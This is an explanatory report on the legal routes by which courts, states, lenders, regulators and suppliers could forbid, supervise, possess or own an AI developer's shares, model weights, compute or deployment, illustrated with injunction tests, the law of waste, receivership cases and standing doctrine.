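# How outsiders can take control of an AI developer's assets, compute or deployment

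## What outsiders could take control of, and how far control can go

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic is an AI developer, as are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI developers train and offer frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Legally, a developer is much like any other company. Shareholders own it, a board of directors runs it, and outsiders have no say unless the law or a contract gives them one.

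Quite a few outsiders have such a rule or contract to rely on. People who claim an injury can sue, and so can state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. Lenders, regulators, national-security officials and suppliers each have their own powers. The control they can get ranges from an order against a single practice to outright ownership, depending on which part of the developer they try to reach.

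### What a developer has

The usual way to take control of a company is through shares and board seats. Whoever holds most of the votes chooses the directors, who decide what the company trains and releases. A company's share structure can prevent a buyer from doing this. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders kept 50.1% of the vote through one special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept another share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All the publicly traded shares together carry the other 49.9% on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so someone who bought them all would still lose any such vote that the founders opposed.

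Large stakes can come with no vote. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a class of shares, held largely by strategic partners, that carries voting rights only where the law requires them. The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share lapses. The commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees voting together can overrule the trust until the share lapses, and that the trust runs the company after that.

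A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called its weights. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and an outsider with one copy and enough hardware can run the model. Stopping everyone else from using it is much harder, because a court or agency that takes the file away can't easily tell whether another copy survives. Outsiders may also already hold rights in a model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032.

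Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run models. Developers own some of it and rent a great deal, and the outsider with the most immediate hold over rented compute is the firm that owns the machines. Anthropic has signed commitments to buy or lease worth roughly $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and the infrastructure around it. The company must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, and The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion. One of its contracts is with SpaceX, for capacity in two data-centre clusters at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel that contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

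Deployment is making a model available to users, through the developer's own service or on customers' machines. With its own service, the developer controls the servers, the accounts and the filters that screen requests, and it can withdraw a model from everyone at short notice. It cannot withdraw a copy that runs on somebody else's hardware in the same way. Control is more complicated for AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away its permissions or tools, and adds a third kind that works in the chips. Different firms may control these stops, and a stop at one point can leave the activity running at another.

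Nobody can seize a developer's staff. American courts do not order people to work for an employer against their will, though they can forbid former employees to disclose trade secrets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites the risk of losing researchers as a reason for Beijing's caution about its own AI companies, because a nationalised laboratory that lost its best ones could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

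Model weights and compute are worth far more together than apart, because an outsider needs both to run the model at scale. An outsider with both could keep today's model running but would probably struggle to build the next one without the people who made it.

### Five degrees of control

The least intrusive thing an outsider can do is forbid one act, because the developer keeps everything it has. A judge can do this with an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction lasts until the case is decided. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks fines. An official can forbid an act with a stop order, which suspends, restricts or withdraws a system. Where a statute allows it, a stop order can take effect before any hearing, and the company has to challenge it afterwards. The US aviation regulator's grounding of two Boeing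 737 models in March 2019, one of Perez's examples, was such an order.

A ban on a company's products can apply nationwide. Under a consent decree (a settlement that a judge enters as an order), the facial-recognition company Clearview AI may not offer its products to the private market anywhere in the United States, according to Edelson, a law firm that represented civil-liberties groups against it. The decree also barred Clearview from the Illinois market altogether for five years.

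Compelling an act takes more work from everyone involved. Someone has to define what counts as compliance and then check for it, which is simple for an order to send parents a written notice and difficult for an order to make a model safe. In spring 2026, Transformer reported that China had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. That order was especially demanding because the deal was already complete.

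Supervision from inside gives the outsider or a nominee continuing access to the company and often a right of approval. A request for supervision may look like a request for a ban. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to prohibit OpenAI from developing new models without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If the court granted that, whoever gave the approval would in practice decide whether OpenAI could develop each new model. Developers sometimes offer supervision themselves. Perez recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators that same month and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. But the company can usually end a voluntary arrangement.

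Taking possession gives an outsider physical or practical control of property without changing who legally owns it. Usually, a court appoints a receiver, a neutral person who takes charge of disputed or endangered property. The receiver collects the income, pays the bills, and preserves or runs the business as the judge directs. The receiver answers to the judge, not to the party that asked for the appointment. At an AI developer, the receiver would first need passwords, encryption keys and access to cloud accounts, as well as staff willing to explain them.

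Ownership gives the most control, because an owner can alter, sell or destroy the asset and keep the profits. Outsiders can become owners by buying the asset or through a forced sale after an unpaid debt. A state can also acquire private property through what is called a taking. The US Constitution requires just compensation for a taking, which is a serious obstacle when the company is valued at more than a trillion dollars. The Cairo Review also notes that a direct takeover would raise questions of governance, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

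The five degrees do not always build on one another. A holder of non-voting shares owns part of a developer but cannot direct it, and an official can halt a launch without owning anything. The Cairo Review uses a different scale for governments, running from visibility (reporting duties and model evaluations) through conditional permission and operational integration to nationalisation. Visibility is a useful addition because an outsider who cannot see what a developer is training will rarely be able to show a judge why the developer should stop.

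### Why courts normally leave owners and directors alone

By default, American law lets a company's own people decide what it does. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. When shareholders challenge a decision, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company unless the shareholder proves otherwise. Evidence of self-dealing or fraud can overcome the presumption, and so can proof of waste, which in company law means giving assets away for nothing of value, but a bad result does not. Judges defer to directors because they know less about the business and see each decision only after it has gone wrong, and because shareholders can sell their shares or elect a different board.

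A stranger to the company also needs a legal right that the developer has violated or is about to violate, and even then the usual remedy is money after a trial. An order that halts a business before trial may ruin a defendant who turns out to be in the right, so judges reserve such orders mainly for irreparable harm, which money paid later could not repair.

A public mission changes this less than one might expect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with a stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware's statute on such corporations lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue to enforce the balance, so the wider public that the mission is meant to benefit cannot.

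The argument for deference assumes that the people who choose the directors also bear the losses, which is doubtful at a frontier developer. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, according to International Business Times, that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the company to insure. Once the company's assets ran out, victims would bear the remaining losses. This is a good reason for a legislature to write a different rule, but a much weaker reason for a judge in a shareholder suit to depart from deference.

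### Which outsider can reach which degree

The table gives the normal position under American law, assuming that the outsider can prove its case.

| Outsider | Forbid | Compel | Supervise | Possess | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private litigants | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely, through a receiver | No |
| Attorneys general | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, often by settlement | Rarely | No |
| Lenders | By contract | By contract | By contract | After default | After default |
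| Regulators | If a statute allows | If a statute allows | If a statute allows | Rarely | No |
| National-security officials | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely, with compensation |
| Suppliers | In effect, by cutting off supply | No | No | Their own equipment only | No |

Private litigants can bring the widest range of complaints but have a poor record of stopping developers. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit, and on 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and closed the case, though Musk promised an appeal, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). In November, four nonprofit groups made a far more ambitious claim, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block their development of AI models.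 The groups relied heavily on the executives' warnings about catastrophic risk, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported. Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but the plaintiffs still have to connect a general danger to a legal right of their own.

Attorneys general can bring a suit more easily because they sue on the public's behalf. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, asking the court to compel compliance with the state's consumer-protection statute, forbid the practices at issue and end an alleged public nuisance. State borders limit what such a suit can achieve. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the statute provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state" and doubts that an order would have force beyond it. A ban on offering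 ChatGPT to minors could be confined to Florida, but a ban on training could not, because a developer trains a model once for users everywhere.

Before a borrower defaults, a lender has little control beyond what the loan agreement gives it. The agreement can forbid new debts, require regular accounts and let the lender carry out inspections, all without a court order. If the borrower defaults, a secured lender, whose agreement gives it a claim on named property, can take that property and have it sold.

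Regulators need a statute, and few exist for AI. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. No American instrument specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. The obstacle was mainly a lack of legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mainly a lack of technical means for physical harms and autonomous systems. A database of reported incidents is not a representative sample, so the 80% figure is a rough guide at best, but the split suggests that new legal powers alone would change little for physical harms and autonomous systems.

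National-security officials can take more control than anyone else in the table, partly because companies tend to comply before anyone has tested the law. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. According to Transformer, the government had no specific authority to block the deployment, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though doing so would have worsened its relationship with Washington. Some weeks later, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. Perez attributes the government's leverage in that case to voluntary agreements.

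A supplier with the right to end its contract can stop a developer without any other legal basis. A cloud company may also have the developer's model weights on its machines, although contract terms and encryption normally prevent it from using them. Its knowledge of what runs on those machines can matter as much as its hardware. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon Web Services alerted US officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

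## The tests a court applies: irreparable harm, waste and the balance of harms

A supplier can cut a developer off without anyone's permission, but most other outsiders have to persuade a judge, who will apply tests that lawyers developed for factories, farms and family companies. An outsider can ask for a preliminary injunction to stop an activity before trial, or can plead waste or ask for a receiver to protect property from the person holding it. These claims protect different interests, and most people who worry about AI have only some of those interests.

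### The four-part test for a preliminary injunction

The leading federal case concerns the US Navy's sonar training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and several others sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. A trial judge imposed six restrictions on the training while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld them. The Navy contested two of them, which required it to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship and to cut the sonar's power by 6 decibels in certain water conditions.

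The Navy won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case at trial.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
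4. The order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The justices called that too lenient, because an injunction is an extraordinary remedy and the plaintiff must clearly show a right to it.

The Navy won on hardship and the public interest rather than on that holding. The trial judge had already found irreparable harm nearly certain, and the appeals court read the Navy's own figures as predicting 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. But senior officers had testified that the two restrictions would spoil realistic training against quiet submarines, and the justices deferred to them. A developer that supplies the armed forces could try the same argument, although the Court said that military interests do not always prevail.

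Some of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning could help a plaintiff who sues over a new AI model. The Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, and the Court considered it relevant that this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. It did not say whether a new activity would require less proof, or how much less. The appeals court had told the Navy to come back if the restrictions left it unable to train, but the justices declined to make the Navy wait for that harm. Roberts wrote, "By then it may be too late." People who fear an AI catastrophe make the same argument, but they are the ones asking for the order, so they have to show that the harm is likely.

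Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept a sliding scale, which lets a plaintiff with a very strong legal claim get an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm. Part of that scale survives in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the court allowed an injunction where the plaintiff raises "serious questions" about the law and the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so this version of the test matters most to them.

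Delay can also defeat a request for an injunction. xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law that sets penalties of $500,000 per violation for AI tools that generate fake nude images. The judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September 2026, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. It has appealed. An outsider who watches a developer train a model for six months and sues just before its release can expect similar difficulty.

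### Judge Posner's formula

Two decades before the sonar case, Judge Richard Posner had turned the same considerations into an inequality. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off its American distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction. Posner reasoned that a judge who rules on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, and should therefore choose the course whose mistakes are likely to cost less. The judge should grant the injunction if, and only if,

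P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where

- P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, which is also the probability that refusing the injunction would be a mistake;
- Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses;
- 1 − P is the probability that the defendant will win at trial, in which case granting the injunction would be a mistake;
- Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant while the injunction lasts.

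If the decision would hurt other people, the judge adds their harm to Hp or Hd. Posner presented the formula as a summary of the usual factors, not a new legal standard. Luther Swygert, one of the other two judges on the case, dissented and criticised both the formula and the result.

P measures the strength of the legal claim, not the physical danger. A plaintiff might have a 90% chance of proving that a developer broke a statute and almost no chance of being harmed by the violation before trial. When the harm is uncertain, the judge accounts for that in Hp by multiplying the size of the harm by the chance that it would happen before trial and that the order would prevent it.

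### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A plaintiff asks a judge to pause a developer's training run until trial, which is 50 weeks away. If the run continues, there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe before then that would cost $10 trillion. The pause would cost the developer $1 billion a week, which nobody would repay. The plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning at trial.

Hp is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, so P × Hp is $60 billion. Hd is 50 weeks at $1 billion, or $50 billion, so (1 − P) × Hd is $35 billion. The first product is larger, so the pause passes the test. With these harms, it would pass for any claim with more than a 20% chance of success.

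Under *Winter* the judge would refuse the injunction, because success and irreparable harm must both be likely, and here the chance of winning is 30% and the chance of catastrophe is 2%. A better lawyer might raise the chance of winning to 90%, but the judge would still refuse because the catastrophe would remain unlikely, even if it were ten times as large.

The formula's answer is fragile, however. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the plaintiff's 30% chance of winning.

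| Invented case | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk, and the pause removes all of it | $60 billion | $35 billion | Grant |
| 1% risk, and the pause removes all of it | $30 billion | $35 billion | Refuse |
| 2% risk, but rivals carry on, so the pause removes only a quarter of it | $15 billion | $35 billion | Refuse |
| 2% risk, and outside testing that costs $1 billion in total removes half of it | $30 billion | $0.7 billion | Grant |

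The result depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%, and nobody can currently tell the two apart in a case like this. It depends just as much on competition, which is much easier to overlook. If several developers are building similar models, an order against one of them may prevent little of the harm, however dangerous its model is. Losses to the developer's customers would also count against the pause.

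In federal court, a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction must normally post security to pay the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Few plaintiffs could cover $50 billion. However, judges sometimes accept a token sum in public-interest cases, and the federal government does not have to post anything.

### Which rule suits rare catastrophes

Courts usually make a plaintiff wait because they can award money afterwards. Damages would be inadequate after a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay and many of the victims might be dead. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that American tort law gives no damages for death itself. Relatives can often recover for their own losses, but someone who instantly kills a person with no family may owe nothing. Because the threat of damages deters so little, a likelihood threshold that ignores the size of the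 harm is hard to defend.

Almost anyone can allege a disaster large enough to tip the balance of harms. Johnson wrote about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A few critics feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson applied a lenient version of the injunction test that some courts used before 2008, under which the plaintiff needed only "serious questions" and a balance of hardships that tipped sharply in the plaintiff's favor. The destruction of the planet would outweigh any hardship to CERN, so the outcome depended on whether the scientific question was serious. No judge could work that out alone, and the hearing might come only ten days after the suit began.

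Quantifying the danger did not help the judge decide. Physicists supporting CERN had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". For an infinite loss, the expected cost is zero if that phrase means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion. Assigning human extinction a finite cost makes the calculation possible but hardly more reliable. Posner had done this for an American collider, assuming a yearly extinction risk of one in ten million and a cost of $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life. He calculated a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the yearly research benefit to $350 million from Posner's $250 million, which Posner had acknowledged was arbitrary. The same experiment then showed a gain of $1.1 billion.

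If judges applied the formula to figures like these, plaintiffs could halt any technology too complicated for a layperson to follow. That is the best defence of the likely-harm rule. But if judges always dismiss such cases, the people who run a dangerous project become the only ones who can assess it. Johnson proposed that judges should instead examine how likely the safety assurances are to be wrong, by looking at four things:

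- whether the theory behind the assurances is new or still in dispute;
- whether there could be errors in the data or calculations;
- whether groupthink or similar habits could have misled the people involved;
- whether those people had a personal interest in the answer.

A judge can examine most of this without understanding the physics. CERN's side had changed its main safety argument twice in ten years. In 1999 it argued that colliders were too weak to make black holes, and in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate. By 2008 its argument relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars. The assurances also became stronger as the assessment moved up the organisation, from no significant risk to "no conceivable danger" and then to ruling out any possibility of danger.

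At an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would include abandoned tests, release deadlines, internal objections and the shareholdings of the people who approved a launch. A court can order a developer to hand over documents about all of these. The evidence might even be better than in the collider case, because a developer can test many dangerous capabilities under controlled conditions, while nobody could test the black-hole theory without running the collider. Under Johnson's method, a judge who finds a poor record of reassurance has reason to trust the reassurance less, but still can't tell whether the remaining danger is 2% or 0.002%. Johnson took no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider.

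At least one appeals court has applied the likely-harm rule with some flexibility. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), five states wanted barriers in the Chicago waterways to keep invasive Asian carp out of the Great Lakes. The Seventh Circuit held that a non-trivial chance of a destructive invasion was enough to show harm at the preliminary injunction stage. It still refused the injunction, mainly because federal agencies were already working on the problem and the order would have been expensive and of doubtful use.

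Regulators have more freedom than judges to act on a small probability of harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the methods that cost least. A regulator can compare methods, gather evidence for a year and revise its rule, whereas a trial judge works from the papers that the two sides filed.

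The caution of the likely-harm rule seems right when a plaintiff seeks a complete halt based on a guessed probability. The rule is much harder to justify for orders that impose little burden, such as the outside testing in the last row of the table, because even a poor estimate of the danger would support them. In the collider dispute, Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who criticised CERN's safety case, suggested a similarly light measure, raising the machine's power in steps. Under the present federal rule, a plaintiff who cannot show likely harm cannot get even an order of that kind.

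### Waste: damage to what someone else will own

Property law has an older way to stop damage before it happens, called the law of waste. Suppose a will leaves a farm to a widow for her lifetime and then to her nephew. The widow, whom lawyers call a tenant for life, can live on the farm and keep its income. The nephew will own it outright when she dies but has no right to use it until then. The law of waste protects his future ownership from damage she might do in the meantime.

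Voluntary waste is deliberate damage, such as demolishing a barn or stripping the land of its timber. Permissive waste is neglect, such as letting a roof leak until the beams rot. Ameliorative waste is a change that makes the property more valuable but different from what the later owner expected to receive. English judges traditionally objected to all three. American judges have become more tolerant of improvements, largely since *Melms v. Pabst Brewing Co.* (1899), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court excused a brewery for demolishing a mansion in Milwaukee because factories and railway tracks had been built around it and nobody wanted to live there any more.

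The later owner can ask a court to forbid threatened waste. In *Vane v. Lord Barnard* (1716), an English lord who had fallen out with his son began stripping the lead, iron and glass from Raby Castle, which the son was due to inherit. The court ordered him to stop and to repair the castle, even though the family's settlement exempted him from ordinary liability for waste. Irreparable harm is seldom hard to prove in such a case, because courts treat every piece of land as unique. The later owner also has a definite right in the property and does not have to prove an injury to the public.

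A few outsiders have that sort of right in something a developer uses. The landlord of a data centre can sue a tenant who wrecks the building. A lender with a mortgage can object when the borrower runs the property down so far that it is worth less than the debt. The owner of leased chips would normally rely on the lease, which is likely to cover damage in more detail than the common law does.

An outsider could not use the doctrine of waste to stop a dangerous model. A developer normally owns its model weights outright, so no one else is entitled to own them later. Microsoft's licence lets it use OpenAI's technology now but does not entitle it to take the technology over later. Future generations have a stake in how AI turns out, but they hold no property interest in the weights. Waste also concerns harm to the property itself, and running a dangerous model does not damage its weights.

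### Corporate waste and the business judgment rule

Waste has a different meaning in company law. In Delaware, directors commit corporate waste when they approve an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value. Almost nothing meets that test. The Walt Disney Company paid its president, Michael Ovitz, about $130 million in severance after 14 months in the job, and in 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not waste. Disney owed him the money under his contract, and it had a rational purpose for agreeing to the original terms, which was to recruit him. In 2009, a waste claim over Citigroup's $68 million departure package for its chief executive, Charles Prince, survived a motion to dismiss, which is rare.

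Waste is the last resort for a shareholder who cannot overcome the business judgment rule. To overcome it, the shareholder needs facts showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or acted in bad faith. If the shareholder shows a conflict that affected most of the board, the directors usually have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. A claim of waste normally belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first ask the board to sue or explain why asking would be futile.

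Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres is unlikely to count as waste, even if the investment turns out to be terrible, because the developer gets data centres in return. Giving away model weights looks closer to waste, but directors could reasonably expect this to attract users or weaken a competitor. The rule also protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety testing. They can say that they are protecting the company from lawsuits and lost customers, and a judge will normally accept it.

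Shareholders have a better chance if they claim instead that the directors did not monitor a central risk at all. Delaware judges let such a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, in 2019 after contaminated products killed three people. They let another proceed against Boeing's directors in 2021 after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346. A frontier developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would be open to the same claim. But in both cases the shareholders sued after the deaths, and any damages in such a suit go to the company, not the victims.

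### When a judge will appoint a receiver

Federal judges treat a receivership as a drastic remedy. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Voso v. Ewton et al* (2016), Judge Amy St. Eve listed the factors that a court weighs:

- fraud by the party who controls the property;
- an imminent danger that the property will be lost, hidden, damaged, reduced in value or squandered;
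- the inadequacy of other legal remedies;
- whether refusing would hurt the applicant more than an appointment would hurt the other side;
- the applicant's chance of winning the case, and the possibility of irreparable injury to the applicant's interest in the property.

In practice, an applicant must first show a recognised right in the property itself. Secured creditors and shareholders may have one, but an ordinary creditor with an unpaid bill does not. This requirement applies even though the fifth factor, a possibility of irreparable injury, sounds easier to meet than the test for an injunction.

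The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to place the energy-drink company that Dominick Voso ran in full receivership, even though he had led an investor to believe that he had put in about $1.5 million of his own money. Voso later admitted that he had put in none, and his 2012 bankruptcy petition listed personal assets of $5,300. The court instead imposed lesser measures on the company while the lawsuit continued. Judges in other cases have tried an audit or an outside overseer before turning to a receiver.

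After a hearing in August 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota put a receiver in charge of two investment businesses in *Timothy A. Kinnetz Revocable Trust v. Benaiah Holdings, Inc*. The judge found evidence of potential fraud, deceptive statements by one of the defendants and an imminent danger that more assets would disappear. The receiver had power to run the businesses for a limited period and sell their assets.

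A secured lender could make a similar case if a developer's executives were moving money out of the company, or perhaps if they were about to let its most valuable weights leak. Shareholders could too, although they would have to explain why the board could not deal with the problem. A campaigner who thinks the model is too dangerous to exist might also want someone else in charge of the weights, but that reason doesn't fit the test because the campaigner has no right in the property and isn't trying to preserve it.

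### Who may ask a court to act

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing before a judge will consider any of these tests. The plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury that is connected to the defendant's conduct and that a favourable decision would probably help remedy.

The collider's opponents failed on all of these. Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii, and lost his appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that the US government did not control CERN, so an order against the government would not have stopped the collider. The decision is not binding precedent, but it relied on ordinary rules of standing.

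The four nonprofit groups that sued the leading American developers in November 2026 have a stronger argument on control, because each developer can stop its own training. But they would have the same difficulty showing an injury in federal court. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI cases in federal court opinions, attributes part of the gap between reported AI incidents and litigation to the need for a concrete injury. Near misses and risks that have not yet hurt an identifiable person seldom reach a judge.

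A group with many members can sometimes show injury even when the risk to each member is small. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on a chemical that depletes the ozone layer. The extra risk of skin cancer for any one person was tiny, but the group had nearly half a million members, and the evidence indicated that two to four of them would develop the disease. This reasoning does not carry over to a catastrophe that would strike everybody or nobody, because a 2% chance of disaster remains 2% however many members the group has.

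People whom a model has harmed can sue for damages, but a past injury alone does not entitle them to an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man choked by police could not seek a ban on chokeholds because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again. A parent whose child still uses a chatbot is therefore better placed to seek an injunction than a parent who has closed the account.

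Public enforcers can often avoid both problems. When the Federal Trade Commission asks for a preliminary injunction, its statute requires the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of success, and courts do not make it prove irreparable harm. Whether an agency gets this easier test depends on the wording of its statute. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal labour board must meet the full four-part test, because Congress had written only that an injunction should be "just and proper".

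A legislature can also change what counts as enough danger. Perez cites a workplace-safety statute that lets the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court to restrain conditions of imminent danger. An inspector can only warn people and recommend that the Secretary sue. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can sue over an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and judges have long read "endangerment" to include a serious risk that has not yet caused injury. Similar wording in an AI statute would let a judge consider a small chance of a very large harm.

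State courts apply their own rules. In California, when a statute authorises an injunction and a public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A developer facing a long halt would try to show this. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when a public body seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, which is the state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare.

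This helps Florida's attorney general in the case against OpenAI, but more with some of the state's requests than with others. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT as well as restrict new models. ChatGPT is already available to the public, and the state can bring evidence of what it has done to children. A presumption of harm is not enough to win the ban on building models, because the state also has to show that training a model can violate a statute about unfair and deceptive trade before anyone has sold or advertised the model.

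## Receivers, custodians, bankruptcy trustees and secured lenders

An injunction leaves a developer's managers in charge of everything it does not forbid. An outsider who wants to replace them needs a receiver, a custodian, a bankruptcy trustee or a lender's claim on the company's property. American courts regularly deal with all of these, mostly because of unpaid debts, fraud or disputes between owners.

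### A receivership from lawsuit to discharge

Nobody can sue for a receiver alone. The applicant has to bring another claim, such as breach of a loan agreement, and ask for a receiver to protect the property while the court decides that claim. According to National Law Review's *A Practical Guide to Federal Equity Receiverships* (2026), secured lenders like receivership because it changes who runs the business without making the lender its owner.

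The receivership of Uncle Nearest, a Tennessee whiskey company, began in the usual way, with a debt to a secured lender. The lender, Farm Credit Mid-America, had a claim on nearly everything the company owned, and the loan agreement capped the loan based on the value of certain assets. In January 2025 the cap was about $44 million and the company owed more than $65 million, so it had to repay over $20 million immediately. These figures come from DLA Piper's *Receivership Order precludes whiskey maker's effort to obtain bankruptcy relief* (2026), which relies mainly on the lender's complaint.

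Farm Credit first tried supervising the company. In April 2025 it agreed to wait in return for $7.5 million, weekly cash-flow reports and an independent director. The company paid but did not appoint the director, and on 28 July Farm Credit sued and asked for a receiver.

The applicant supports such a request with sworn statements. The judge in this case decided on 14 August that a receiver was necessary, then compared the candidates and signed the order on 22 August, 25 days after the suit began.

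No comprehensive federal statute lists a receiver's powers, so they depend largely on the wording of the court's order. The order in the Uncle Nearest case gave the receiver, Phillip Young, exclusive control of the company's assets and all the powers of its officers and directors. It also barred those officers and directors from interfering.

The receiver then takes possession. A Texas court authorised the receiver for the parent company of Infowars, Alex Jones' media business, to demand bank records and cryptocurrency wallets, freeze accounts, change locks and bring in sheriffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Infowars Receiver Offers Path to Clear Logjam on $1 Billion Debt* (2025). To take control of property in other federal districts, a federal receiver must file copies of the complaint and the appointment order in each district within ten days. A developer may keep copies of its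 weights in data centres in several states and countries. The receiver could reach most of these copies through the company's system administrators, but would need a foreign court's help if someone abroad refused to cooperate.

Owners sometimes move property before a receiver can get to it. According to VinePair's *Uncle Nearest Receiver Files Letter of Intent to Sell the Whiskey Brand*, Uncle Nearest's founder, Fawn Weaver, testified that she had transferred about $20 million to an account controlled by another of her companies so that the receiver or the lender could not take it. The judge later extended the receivership to that company. Copied model weights would be harder to trace than money because they would not leave a trail in bank records.

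Once in control, the receiver can run the business, sell it, or run it and then sell it. Young has kept Uncle Nearest operating at a loss while three potential buyers compete for its assets. A receiver can also control the company's lawsuits. In autumn 2026 Uncle Nearest agreed to drop its negligence claims against Farm Credit as part of a deal to reduce its debt, according to The Duck's *Uncle Nearest Reaches Debt Agreement With Lender*.

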